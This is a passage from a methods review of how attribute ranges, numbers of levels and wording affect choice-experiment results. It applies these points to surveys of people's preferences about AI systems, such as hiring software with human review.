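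*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) found the same pattern in purchases of real products. Participants first stated how much they would pay for a larger and a smaller version of each product, such as 40 or 20 cups of coffee. They later chose the larger version, the smaller version or neither at varying prices, and some of their choices had real consequences. In a standard model, raising the price of one version can only reduce the number of people who buy anything. Focusing also predicts a fall when the larger version already costs more than it is worth to the buyer. Relative thinking allows purchases to rise, because raising the larger version's price further makes the smaller version's price seem less important. Purchases did rise when the range of prices widened, and the average participant was willing to pay around 17% more when the choice included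 a seemingly irrelevant option.

A later experiment points the other way. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, repeated the test with work contracts on Prolific, the platform that Wang and colleagues used, and added a version with more attributes. The fixed contracts paid 2.20 pounds for 9 counting tasks or 2.70 pounds for 12. In the more complex version, each contract also required participants to translate numbers into letters and to spend some minutes waiting. About 400 people took part in each condition. The table shows the share who preferred the contract with less pay and less counting:

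| Version | Wide range of counting tasks | Wide range of pay | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 |
| Two attributes, under time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 |

(Rounding accounts for the gap of a tenth of a point in the first row.)

A positive difference means that people gave more weight to the attribute with the wider range, as focusing predicts. Bondi and colleagues found no detectable effect of range with two attributes, so they did not reproduce the earlier result. They found a large effect with four attributes, and the increase in the effect from two attributes to four was statistically significant (p = 0.01). People also showed focusing when offered a £0.50 bonus for answering within 30 seconds, but the evidence that time pressure itself made the difference is weaker (p = 0.08).

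It is unclear why the two-attribute results differ. Bondi and colleagues used fewer and easier tasks than the original experiment, and their participants took longer to answer, with a median of 35 seconds compared with 19. The original participants might have relied on relative thinking because they were in a hurry, but when Bondi and colleagues hurried their own participants, they found focusing instead. They conclude that relative thinking in this kind of test depends on details of the design or on who takes part.

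The result with four attributes seems more relevant to surveys about AI. Wang and colleagues described each hiring system with six attributes, so a wider range of error rates may well have drawn applicants' attention to errors and made each percentage point matter more. The comparison is not exact, though, because participants in the contract experiments saw all four contracts side by side, including the extreme ones, while applicants saw two systems at a time and would have had to remember the rest.

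In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström found that people were more likely to choose an option when added options widened the range of its strongest attribute, which also supports focusing. Bondi and colleagues report that this effect was weaker when the experiment showed payments as numbers rather than graphs, or made people wait before answering. The hiring survey used numbers and words, so it may have produced less focusing than a graphical version would have.

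People may also do both, first deciding which attributes to look at and then judging differences relative to the range. Bushong and colleagues sketch a model of this kind, which they admit is crude. In one version, each attribute generally gets half the attention of the attribute with the next wider range. Applied to the average effects in the hiring experiment, this model predicts that narrowing the range of error rates could make each percentage point count for more or for less. If the highest error rate fell from 28% to 22%, accuracy would still have the second-widest range, after a human decision, and each percentage point would count for more. If it fell further to 20%, accuracy would drop behind an appeal and get half as much attention, so each percentage point would count for less. A study that compared only two ranges could easily miss this pattern.

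### Attributes that are hard to judge

The size of a range effect may also depend on how easily people can judge a value on its own. *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (2005) examined choices between products that differed on two attributes, one easier to judge than the other. When both ranges widened, preference shifted towards the option with more of the easily judged attribute. Most job seekers can imagine what it means for a human to make the hiring decision, but few know whether wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified applicants is a good or bad error rate for a hiring system. If the finding carries over, wider ranges would weaken the influence of error rates more than that of attributes people can judge easily.

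Some of these effects may have a more rational explanation. A respondent who doesn't know what error rate to expect may infer from the survey that 10% is good and 30% is bad because these are the best and worst rates on offer. The range would then change beliefs rather than the weight people give to errors. Bushong and colleagues accept that such inferences matter in some situations but doubt that they explain everything. They cite experiments by Mellers and Cooke that found range effects even for percentage scores, whose limits of 0 and 100 everyone knows. Error rates have the same limits, but knowing them doesn't tell an applicant what rate is normal for hiring software, so inference remains a plausible explanation in surveys about AI.

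### Averages over systems and over people

The size of an average marginal component effect depends on how often each level of the other attributes appears, which is a problem even if ranges have no psychological effect. Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai therefore argue that researchers should weight profiles by how common they are in the population of interest, instead of weighting all levels equally as most studies do.

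Reweighting the error rates would probably make little difference in the hiring experiment. The effect of a human decision was about five points smaller at the highest error rate than at the two lower ones. If 80% of the systems had the lowest error rate and 10% had each of the others, the average effect would be about 28.1 points. If 80% had the highest rate instead, it would be about 24.9. This calculation doesn't account for the change in the systems that each one is compared with, and it can't cover error rates outside the survey. The right weights would also be hard to know, because many of the AI systems that regulators want to ask about do not exist yet.

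Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik have pointed out that an AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, because it reflects the strength of people's preferences as well as their direction. The levels of the other attributes can determine whether this happens.

Suppose a survey varies only the error rate and whether a human reviews the decision. Of the respondents, 55% like human review and would accept an error rate up to 3 percentage points higher to get it. The other 45% dislike it, perhaps because they don't want a stranger to read their file, and would accept an error rate up to 15 points higher to avoid it. Everyone answers without mistakes, and each level appears equally often.

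| Error rates in the survey | Effect of review among the 55% | Effect of review among the 45% | AMCE of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | +50 points | −50 points | +5 points |
| 10% and 20% | +25 points | −50 points | −8.75 points |

With error rates of 10% and 12%, both groups choose based on human review whenever only one system offers it. With rates of 10% and 20%, the majority give up review whenever the other system makes fewer errors, while the minority still avoid review in every case. The AMCE of human review changes from positive to negative, even though most people like human review and preferences are the same in both surveys.

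Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto have defended the AMCE against this criticism. They argue that strength of preference should count, because real candidates differ in many ways at once and voters almost never face a choice in which all else is equal. They also show that in elections the AMCE is the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, however much voters differ. For questions about winning, they propose estimating the probability of victory from the same data.

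This defence works for some claims about AI and not for others. A company that wants to know whether human review would attract more customers needs an average effect, estimated for a market where rival systems have realistic error rates. But an AMCE alone can't support a legislator's claim that most people want human review, because an average effect doesn't show what a majority prefers.

In the hiring experiment, the majority and the average probably agree. Wang and colleagues compared how often each applicant chose systems with and without a human decision-maker, and 77% of the 1,911 applicants who saw both kinds favoured those with a human. This measure is noisy because each person completed only eight tasks. But applicants differed only slightly more than in a simulation where everyone had the same preference (standard deviation 0.30 against 0.27), so there is little sign of a large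 minority strongly opposed to human involvement.

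## Experiments that change the range of an attribute

*Sensitivity of willingness to pay estimates to the level of attributes* (Ryan and Wordsworth, 2000) is an early test of range effects in health. Ryan and Wordsworth asked women in the Tayside area of Scotland to choose between cervical screening programmes with six attributes. Two groups of women received different levels for three of the attributes, including price. The coefficients of five of the six attributes did not differ significantly between the groups, but mean willingness to pay differed significantly for four of the five non-price attributes.

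Both results can be true because all five values share the price coefficient as their denominator. If the price coefficient is 30% smaller in one group and nothing else changes, all five values are 43% higher in that group. The four significant differences could therefore all come from one changed coefficient, which makes them closer to one finding than to four.

Ratios can also differ significantly when none of the coefficients do. Suppose the coefficient on an attribute is 1.5 standard errors higher in one group and the price coefficient is 1.5 standard errors lower, and the two errors are independent and equal in proportional terms. Neither change is significant, but both move the ratio in the same direction. Measured in those standard errors, the combined change is 3 and its own standard error is about 1.4, so the ratio differs by 2.1 of its standard errors, which is significant at the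 5% level.

A difference in scale can't explain the Tayside result, because scale cancels out of willingness to pay. The result is therefore evidence against constant weights, at least if utility falls linearly with price. It doesn't show whether recoding is partial or full, which would require comparing the size of the change with the change in the range. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the price levels, since the levels of two other attributes also changed. Ryan and Wordsworth thought the differences might not matter for policy. That is plausible for ranking screening features, because the ranking stays the same if all values rise by the same factor. It is less plausible for deciding whether a feature is worth its cost.

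### Higher payments and a smaller weight on cost

The Danish study *Conjoint analysis. The cost variable* (Skjoldborg and Gyrd-Hansen, 2003) used 1,991 interviews in which people made three choices between hospitals and three between health-care systems. When the range of costs was wider and included higher payments, each unit of cost had less weight, so willingness to pay was higher. Relative thinking and recoding predict this result, while the focusing model predicts the reverse.

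Ordinary economics also predicts the reverse, that a wider range of costs should make willingness to pay a little lower. People who have paid more have less money left, so each further euro should matter slightly more to them. If a household earns 3,000 euros a month and its utility is the logarithm of its income, a payment of 100 euros makes the next euro about 3% more valuable.

But another kind of curvature would produce the Danish pattern without any range effect. Some people may object to paying any amount for health care. Suppose any surcharge lowers the utility of the invented insurer's customers by 0.5 units, plus 0.025 for each dollar. With surcharges of 0, 10 and 20 dollars, a straight line through the three levels falls by 0.05 per dollar, and a human review worth 1 unit appears to be worth 20 dollars a month. With surcharges of 0, 20 and 40 dollars, the line falls by only 0.0375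 per dollar, and the same review appears to be worth about 27 dollars. The wider range spreads the fixed objection over more dollars, so each dollar seems to matter less.

Skjoldborg and Gyrd-Hansen tested for such an objection by adding a separate term for having to pay anything. Some other attributes then lost statistical significance, and others changed sign. Their range result could therefore reflect partial or full recoding, or constant weights combined with a dislike of paying. Researchers who include a free option in an AI survey face the same ambiguity if they fit a single straight line to the price.

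### Recoding costs into categories

Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *How does cost matter in health-care discrete-choice experiments?*, used five experiments to test whether each unit of money has the same value at every cost level. Economists expect this to be nearly true when costs are a small share of income, but it often was not. Johnson and colleagues suggest that respondents treated the steps between cost levels as equal, even when the amounts between them differed.

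If the monthly costs are 10, 50 and 200 dollars, for example, someone who recodes treats the 40-dollar step and the 150-dollar step as the same, so each dollar counts for almost four times as much in the first step as in the second. No single figure for willingness to pay describes such a person, because the figure depends on where the researcher placed the levels.

This is the classic case for full recoding in health surveys, but Johnson and colleagues inferred recoding from the shape of the cost effect, and people who really mind the first dollars most would produce a similar shape. They argue that recoding is the better explanation because costs this small should not change the value of money much. They add that insurance may encourage recoding, because insured patients rarely pay the full price and may not take the stated amounts literally.

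Researchers can estimate a separate coefficient for each cost level, and *Calculating willingness-to-pay with discrete cost and random coefficients in discrete choice experiments* gives guidance for this case. The estimates show the curve, but not whether it comes from preferences or from recoding.

Johnson and colleagues warn that recoding may also distort trade-offs that involve other numerical attributes, which in surveys about AI would include error rates.

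### Costs four times as high in Poland

A recent Polish experiment is a much harder test of full recoding. Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, asked 1,299 adults to choose one of two drugs against cardiovascular disease, or neither. The drugs differed only in their annual cost and in the number of deaths they would prevent per 1,000 people over ten years (one, two or four). Each respondent completed 12 of these tasks and saw one of three sets of costs, assigned at random. Each cost in the low set was doubled in the medium set and quadrupled in the high set.

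If respondents fully recoded the costs, they would treat 1,200 zloty in the high set like 300 zloty in the low set, and their apparent willingness to pay would quadruple. The table compares this prediction with the estimates, which are converted from the value of a statistical life into annual payments per person.

| Annual costs shown (zloty) | Respondents | Payment for two deaths prevented rather than one | Prediction under full recoding | Payment for four deaths prevented rather than one |
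|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 300 | 416 | 102 | 102 (baseline) | 229 |
| 100 to 600 | 433 | 91 | 204 | 229 |
| 200 to 1,200 | 450 | 113 | 409 | 257 |

The averages change little with the costs. The largest gap is about 25%, between the medium and high groups, and no difference between groups is statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the average of 113 zloty runs from 67 to 172), but precise enough to reveal a fourfold increase. Full recoding by most respondents is therefore very unlikely here, but constant weights and modest partial recoding both remain possible.

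The coefficients behind these averages changed more. The model lets the dislike of cost vary between respondents, and the median dislike per 100 zloty works out at 1.11 in the low-cost group and 0.48 in the high-cost group. This is a fall of 57%, while full recoding would produce a fall of 75%. Noisier choices in the high-cost group could explain some of the fall, because the coefficients on preventing two and four deaths were also smaller there, by 23% and 29%. But noise alone would also have shrunk the coefficient for the general preference for taking a drug, which was slightly larger in the high-cost group (4.95 against 4.45).

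The median dislike of cost fell by roughly 40% relative to the coefficients on deaths prevented. In the formula $w(\Delta)=\Delta^{\gamma}$, this gives a $\gamma$ of about −0.4, while the average payments give about −0.1. The two estimates can differ because respondents varied greatly in how much they minded the cost, and an average of individual payments need not follow the ratio of typical coefficients. In a second model, which added respondents' characteristics and the survey treatments, Zawadzki and colleagues did find a significant difference between the high-cost and low-cost groups. Partial recoding seems more likely to me, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against full recoding.

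Curvature remains a possible explanation because the model fits a straight line to the costs in each group. The low and medium sets both include 100, 200 and 300 zloty, so comparing the effect of a rise from 100 to 300 zloty in these two groups would remove the problem.

The top cost also limits what a survey can measure. If someone would pay 500 zloty for a drug, every price in the low set is acceptable, and their choices show only that they would pay at least 300. The model estimates the rest from assumptions about how preferences vary. Zawadzki and colleagues therefore recommend including one cost high enough to put most people off and keeping the steps between costs small, although this requires a larger sample.

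The experiment also tested whether people need to learn the range. Half of each group saw a list of all the levels before the first task, and this made no significant difference to their choices. It also didn't matter whether the first task contained the highest or lowest cost. After the 12 tasks, respondents stated the most they would pay to prevent one death per 1,000. The mean was 356 zloty in the low-cost group, 361 in the medium group and 416 in the high-cost group, but these differences were not significant. Everyone had just accepted or rejected other randomly chosen amounts, which may have affected their answers, so this last comparison doesn't isolate whether the earlier costs stayed in people's minds.

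The Polish tasks had only two attributes, which made them much simpler than most surveys about AI. Bondi and colleagues found no range effect with two attributes and strong focusing with four, so a small effect in Poland doesn't mean the effect will be small when people compare six features of a hiring system.

### Worse outcomes in a pandemic survey

Range tests can also vary attributes other than money. In *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, Mühlbacher, Sadler and Jordan (2022) asked 3,006 people in Germany to choose between pandemic scenarios with different restrictions and consequences. They randomly gave each respondent one of two versions, which differed only in the worst level of four attributes. For example, the highest risk of infection was 25% in one version and 35% in the other. Researchers call this a scope test because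 it checks whether people respond to the size of what they are offered.

Mühlbacher and colleagues calculated how much additional infection risk people would accept to avoid each of the other outcomes. People accepted more in the version with the worse outcomes. This increase is consistent with both sensitivity to size and full recoding. If the whole range of infection risk has the same weight in both versions, each percentage point counts for less when the range extends to 35%, and every trade-off expressed in percentage points rises by 40%. The table gives both predictions for avoiding the worst level, assuming straight-line effects under constant weights.

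| Outcome to avoid | Worst level in the two versions | Predicted rise, constant weights | Predicted rise, full recoding | Reported rise in accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of own income | 75% or 100% | 33% | 40% | Much greater |
| Excess deaths | 16,000 or 24,000 | 50% | 40% | Somewhat greater |
| Fall in economic output | 20% or 25% | 25% | 40% | Somewhat greater |

Neither prediction matches the reported pattern well. With constant weights, the increase should be largest for deaths, and with full recoding it should be the same for all three. A better test would use only levels that appear in both versions, such as a 50% loss of income. The infection risk people would accept to avoid that loss should not change if weights are constant, but should still rise by 40% under full recoding.

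Mühlbacher and colleagues describe the results from the two versions as nearly congruent. For their main analysis, they combined the data and treated 25% and 35% as one level, which they acknowledge is methodologically somewhat flawed. Similar coefficients would not be reassuring, because if a 35% risk of infection lowers utility no more than a 25% risk does, people are responding to the risk's position as the worst level rather than to its size.

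The combined results offer another clue about recoding, because the levels were unevenly spaced. The first 800 excess deaths lowered utility by 0.48, the next 3,200 by 0.61 and the next 4,000 by 0.51. These drops are nearly equal even though the numbers of deaths differ by a factor of up to five, as recoding predicts. But losing the first 10% of income lowered utility by 0.25, and losing another 15% lowered it by 0.72, so people did not treat all steps alike. The pattern for deaths could also reflect a genuine view that going from no excess deaths to some is especially bad.

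The combined estimates also imply that respondents would, on average, accept an infection risk of about 37% to avoid losing 75% or 100% of their income, although no scenario in the survey contained a risk above 35%.

### Evidence from outside health

Health researchers have run too few of these tests to settle how common the effect is, and price tests on other goods have had mixed results. According to the review by Zawadzki and colleagues, Hanley and colleagues (2005) found no significant effect of different price levels, while Carlsson and Martinsson (2008) found that higher prices could raise willingness to pay. In *Choke price bias in choice experiments*, Mørkbak, Christensen and Gyrd-Hansen varied only the maximum price of minced pork and found that it affected the results. They had expected either no effect or one caused by people's limited incomes.

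Some of the effect may be avoidable. Johnson and colleagues suggested showing levels graphically or adding "cheap talk", a short script that warns people about common errors in answering hypothetical questions. Zawadzki and colleagues report that Börger and colleagues (2025) have since reduced the influence of the price levels by combining such a script with reminders that respondents could choose neither option.

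### How an AI survey could test for range effects

None of the AI choice experiments described earlier randomised a range, but the Polish results allow a rough estimate of how much a range could matter. If the weight of errors in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues changed with $\gamma$ between −0.1 and −0.4, halving the range of error rates would reduce the apparent value of a human decision from about 19 percentage points of wrongful rejections to somewhere between 14 and 18. The change would be noticeable, but the experiment would still find that applicants value human involvement. This is only a guess, since people may treat an unfamiliar error rate quite differently from a sum of money.

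A direct test could show one group error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and another group 10%, 20% and 50%. Suppose each ten-point step in the first group has an effect of 1, measured relative to the effect of a human decision so that differences in scale cancel out. The theories then make distinct predictions for the second group:

| Theory | Effect of 20% rather than 10% errors | Effect of 50% rather than 20% errors |
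|---|---|---|
| Constant weights | 1 | 3 |
| Weights that fall in proportion to the range | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Recoding into "low", "medium" and "high" | 1 | 1 |
| Focusing, with $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The step from 10% to 20% is the same in both groups, so curvature can't explain a change in its effect. But this step alone would not reveal whether people recode the rates into categories, because recoding and constant weights predict the same effect for it. The researcher also has to look at the step to 50%, where curvature could matter again. A third group with rates of 10%, 30% and 50% would help, because people who recode would treat 30% as they would treat 20% in the second group.

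*Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany* (Mühlbacher, Sadler and Fischer, 2026) is the protocol for a study that will include a test of this kind for cost. The study covers digital health, which includes health apps and telehealth, and aims to recruit 4,250 to 4,300 participants, mostly members of the public. For a random half, the highest monthly cost will be 10 euros higher than for the others. The lower costs that both halves share will allow a comparison like the one above.

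Whether a 10-euro increase is enough depends on the original top cost. Under full recoding, an increase from 20 to 30 euros would raise willingness to pay by 50%, but an increase from 50 to 60 euros would raise it by only 20%. The study divides its participants among four choice experiments of about 1,000 people each. If the standard error of willingness to pay were 10% in each half of one experiment, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 40%, but would usually miss one of 20% unless they pooled the four experiments.

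## Experiments that change the number of levels

Researchers can also keep an attribute's end points and add levels between them, such as an error rate of 20% in a survey that previously used only 10% and 30%. If people's preferences stay the same, the added levels should not change how much they prefer the best level to the worst, the attribute's relative importance, or any trade-off rate. But marketing researchers have often found that the attribute becomes more important, which they call the number-of-levels effect.

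Imran Currim, Charles Weinberg and Dick Wittink reported the number-of-levels effect in 1981, in a study of subscriptions to a performing arts series. Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Nutter (1982), in *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes*, found it again when MBA students ranked hypothetical summer jobs, with randomly assigned groups seeing different numbers of levels for two of the job attributes. The effect can be large. Orme and Hewett (2023), in *Number of Levels Effect in CBC*, cite a 1991 test with refrigerators in which energy cost became more than twice as important when it had four levels instead of two.

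### Why rankings exaggerate importance

Some of the effect in the early studies comes from the way importance is calculated. Suppose a customer ranks every combination of error rate and human review, and cares so much about review that the error rate only breaks ties. With error rates of 10% and 30% there are four systems, which score 4 for the best down to 1 for the worst. Systems with 10% errors score 3 on average and those with 30% score 2, a difference of 1. The difference for human review is 2. An attribute's importance is its share of the total difference, so the error rate's is 1 out of 3, or 33%. Adding a 20% error rate makes six systems, and the differences become 2 for the error rate and 3 for review. The error rate's importance rises to 40%, although the customer's preferences haven't changed.

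| Error rates in the survey | Importance if errors only break ties | Importance if errors always decide |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 33% | 67% |
| 10%, 20% and 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Four rates from 10% to 30% | 43% | 86% |

Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The effect of differences in the number of attribute levels on conjoint results*, were surprised to find that the effect of the number of levels was just as strong with ratings. Ratings should avoid this problem, because people can give two systems almost the same score.

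Average marginal component effects (AMCEs) can have the same problem as rankings. If the customer who uses errors only to break ties always chooses consistently, the AMCE of the lowest rather than the highest error rate is 25 percentage points with two levels, 33 with three and 37.5 with four. With more levels, two systems are less likely to have the same error rate, so more choices depend on it. Noisy answers make the problem much smaller. In the invented insurer survey, where choices follow the logit formula, removing the 20% error rate would reduce the AMCE of accuracy only from 36.7 to 35.0 points and would not change the part-worths.

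### Two extra levels against three times the range

Peeter Verlegh, Hendrik Schifferstein and Dick Wittink (2002) compared the number-of-levels effect with the range effect. They measured attribute importance in five ways: with a conjoint task that showed complete product descriptions, with ratings of how attractive each level was, with regression coefficients, with graded comparisons between pairs, and by asking people directly. The range affected all five measures, but the number of levels affected only two. In the conjoint task, adding two intermediate levels changed importance about as much as tripling the range.

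This comparison doesn't give the absolute size of the effect. If weights stayed constant, tripling the range of an attribute with an importance of 25% would raise its importance to 50%. If respondents partly recoded the levels, both tripling the range and adding two levels would have a smaller effect. Either way, the result is awkward for conjoint research, because a wider range should raise an attribute's importance but extra levels in the middle should not.

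Verlegh and his colleagues think the most likely cause is that people spread levels evenly, both in their minds and on the response scale. Someone who rates two prices might score them 4 and 7 out of 10. With four prices, the same person might use 2, 4, 6 and 8 to tell them apart, so the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive doubles. A choice experiment has no rating scale, which removes part of this mechanism, but people could still spread the levels out in their minds.

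### Attention to less familiar levels

Another explanation is that people pay more attention to levels they have seen less often. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, give the example of a survey that shows every combination of a four-level and a two-level attribute. Each level of the four-level attribute appears twice, and each level of the two-level attribute appears four times. The levels of the four-level attribute are therefore less familiar and draw more attention.

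On this account, an attribute's importance depends on how many levels it has compared with the others. Earlier experiments could not test this because they changed the number of levels for several attributes at once. For example, one attribute might go from four levels to two between versions while another went from two to four. A difference in importance could then come from the levels removed from the first attribute or from those added to the second.

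De Wilde and colleagues ran three experiments in which people stated the most they would pay for each product. In the first, the number-of-levels effect appeared only when one attribute had more levels than the other. In the second, both attributes had the same number of levels, but the levels of one appeared less often, and that attribute gained importance. In the third, an attribute with fewer levels gained importance because its levels were less familiar. The number of levels alone cannot easily explain the last two results. They show that familiarity can produce the effect, but not that it is the only cause.

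Relative thinking could also contribute in choice experiments. When an experiment uses only two error rates, systems with different rates always differ by the full range. Adding intermediate rates creates smaller differences. If each percentage point counts for more when the difference is small, the estimated effect of the full range will be larger. Focusing instead predicts that intermediate levels make an attribute less important.

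### Choice surveys with up to 21 levels

Orme and Hewett tested the effect in two choice experiments for Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint software and so has an interest in the effect being small. In one, 575 people chose between televisions priced from 500 to 1,000 dollars, and in the other, 801 people chose between electric cars that could drive 150 to 450 miles on a charge. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to surveys in which the price or driving range had 2, 3, 4, 11 or 21 levels. The table shows the relative importance of that attribute, averaged over three methods of calculation.

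| Number of levels | Television price | Driving range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 21 | 38% | 56% |

Importance was higher with 11 or 21 levels than with two, but the increases were much smaller than in the refrigerator test. For televisions, only the difference between 3 and 11 levels was statistically significant, and one significant result among ten possible comparisons could easily be chance. The television sample was also poor, and the researchers removed 59% of the people recruited because they had answered an earlier part of the survey too inconsistently. The car survey had better respondents, and half of its comparisons were significant.

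These results rule out the idea that people simply count the steps between levels. If each step had the same value regardless of its size, going from 2 to 21 levels would multiply the effect of price by 20 and raise its importance from 28% to about 89%, but its importance rose only to 38%. Marco Hoogerbrugge's experiment in 2000 also found that increasing the number of levels from three to five, eight or nine had little or no effect.

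The method of calculation mattered more than the number of levels. With two levels, driving range had an importance of 56% in a model of the whole group, but 33% when Orme and Hewett calculated importance for each person and averaged the results. A likely reason is that people disagree about brands. In the group model, the preferences of someone who prefers Tesla and someone who prefers Ford cancel out, so brand looks less important and driving range more important, even though brand matters to both people. With the second method, going from 2 to 21 levels raised the importance of driving range by 12 percentage points, about half the gap between the two methods.

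### A third level in a maternity survey

The main test in health is Ratcliffe and Longworth's *Investigating the Structural Reliability of a Discrete Choice Experiment* (2002). They randomly gave women who had recently given birth one of two questionnaires about care during labour. The attributes were the same in both versions except that two had only their highest and lowest levels in one version and an additional middle level in the other.

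When the two attributes had a middle level, their relative importance rose, while that of the other attributes stayed fairly stable. More consistent answers probably do not explain this, since they would have raised every coefficient together. Ratcliffe and Longworth conclude that people give an attribute more weight when it has more levels, although they call their evidence on the method's reliability mixed.

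The coding of the levels matters in comparisons like this one. Suppose a researcher codes the levels from worst to best as 0 and 1 in the two-level version and as 0, 1 and 2 in the three-level version. The coefficient in the three-level version then covers only half the range, so equal coefficients would mean that the effect of the whole range was twice as large in that version. Relative importance avoids this problem as long as the researcher calculates it from the best and worst levels.

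The result fits more than one explanation. Adding a middle level makes each level of an attribute appear less often, so its levels also become less familiar compared with those of the unchanged attributes. Both attributes gained a level at the same time, so the study doesn't show the effect of adding a level to only one.

The effect in this study runs in the same direction as in the marketing evidence, and random assignment makes the result more convincing than a comparison between separate surveys. But this is a single test in one area of care, and Ratcliffe and Longworth recommend further research into how much the effect matters, so the study is a weak basis for correcting the results of other surveys.

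### Length of life with six levels instead of three

A study of health and length of life provides weaker evidence because it did not randomise the number of levels. Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues (2017), in *Using Discrete Choice Experiments with duration to model EQ-5D-5L health state preferences*, asked 2,002 people in the United Kingdom to choose between lives that differed in length and health. Researchers use such choices to value each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Two of the three versions used six durations between six months and ten years, while an earlier British study had used only three (one, five and ten years).

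If the extra durations had made people care more about length of life and less about health, poor health would have seemed less bad. The worst health state was valued higher in one six-duration version (−0.706) than in the earlier study (−0.845), but not in the other six-duration version (−0.852). The two versions showed different pairs of lives, so the choice of pairs probably mattered at least as much as the number of durations.

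Mulhern and colleagues note other differences from the earlier study, including the panel of respondents and the number of choices each person made. The durations differed in only 15% of the earlier pairs, compared with 58% in the version that produced the higher value. People who saw that version had many more opportunities to trade health for length of life, which could have changed the result even with the same three durations.

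### Unequal numbers of levels in surveys about AI

In the hiring experiment, the two attributes with three levels, the error rate and who decides, had the largest effects (28.5 and 27.2 points). The four attributes with two levels had effects of 6.8 to 15.6 points. If the order were random, the three-level attributes would take the top two places one time in 15.

Either a number-of-levels effect or real preferences could produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues had predicted that human involvement would matter more than an appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit, because it changes who has the final say. Each attribute's number of levels was the same for every applicant, so the data can't show whether a different number would have changed the results.

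Going from two to three levels made no consistent difference in the television and car surveys. If the same is true of the hiring survey, the extra level explains none of the gap of about 12 points between the effects of a human decision and an appeal. Even if the extra level had raised the effect of a human decision by half, the effect with two levels would have been about 18 points, still slightly above the 15.6 points for an appeal. Differences in familiarity were also modest, since each applicant saw 16 systems, with each error rate appearing about five times and each level of a two-level attribute eight times. A human decision therefore probably matters more to applicants than an appeal, but how much more is uncertain.

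A follow-up could show half the applicants only the 10% and 30% error rates. With as many applicants as the original experiment, it would have a good chance of detecting a change of about four points in the effect of accuracy. If including the middle error rate had inflated that effect by half, removing that rate would reduce the effect by 9.5 points. The same test would be harder to run on the decision-maker attribute, because removing one of the two human roles would also change what a human decision means.

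Unequal numbers of levels are common in research on medical AI. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the systematic review discussed earlier, lists the levels used in 28 choice experiments. In 20 of them, some attributes had more levels than others, and in two of those 20 the number ranged from two to six. Of the other eight, five used three levels for every attribute, two used two and one used four.

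We can check the review's main finding, that people care most about effectiveness, against the eight experiments in which every attribute had the same number of levels. Six of them included at least one effectiveness attribute, and an effectiveness attribute came first in three of those six, when we would expect one or two by chance. In the experiments with unequal numbers of levels, an effectiveness attribute came first in 11 of 16. The samples are too small to tell whether the two rates really differ, but effectiveness often comes first even when no attribute has extra levels.

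The number of levels is also relevant to the disagreement over accuracy and explanation. In the American survey by Bracic and colleagues, the AI's performance had four levels and the clinician's presence had two, which may have exaggerated performance's lead. The Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues used three levels for every attribute, so having fewer levels than other attributes can't explain why performance mattered so little there.

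Some researchers try to avoid the effect when they design the survey. Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, cite it as a reason for giving every attribute of an app for quitting smoking three or four levels. Orme and Hewett recommend at least three levels for numerical attributes, and preferably four. Adding levels to yes-or-no features is more difficult. A survey could offer no appeal, a quick check or a full second review, but the new wording would also tell applicants what the appeal involves, which alone could change its importance.

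## Experiments that change the wording and presentation

A survey can describe the same AI system as right in 95% of cases or wrong in 5%. Psychologists call this attribute framing, and a standard example is meat described as 75% lean or 25% fat. People generally rate things more highly when they read the positive version. If the wording also changes how people trade accuracy against other features, survey results depend on which version the researcher chose.

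Two descriptions are equivalent only if a reader can work out either one from the other. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, a row headed "Accuracy" showed applicants the share of qualified people a system wrongly rejects. "Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants" is equivalent to "correctly accepts 90% of qualified applicants", but not to "90% accurate", because accuracy also depends on how many unqualified applicants the system accepts. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are qualified and the system wrongly rejects two of them. It gets 98 of the 100 decisions right if it rejects every unqualified applicant, but only 58 if it accepts half of them.

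### Accuracy against error rates in a choice of AI system

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, tested equivalent wordings directly. They asked 468 people, recruited through Prolific, to choose an AI system for an organisation to use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. Half of the conditions described the systems by their accuracy and half by their error rate:

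| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | Full |
| B | 85% | 15% | Partial |
| C | 95% | 5% | None |

Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error wording to push people towards system C, because it draws attention to losses. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. The odds of preferring a more accurate system (the probability of choosing one divided by the probability of not choosing one) were 0.81 times as high with the accuracy wording as with the error wording (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14).

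This interval leaves a lot open. The table shows what it means for people who chose a medical system and did not have to justify their choice, using the coefficients of the study's model:

| Wording | Odds ratio | Share choosing system C |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 (reference) | 41% |
| Accuracy, lower end of the interval | 0.58 | 29% |
| Accuracy, best estimate | 0.81 | 36% |
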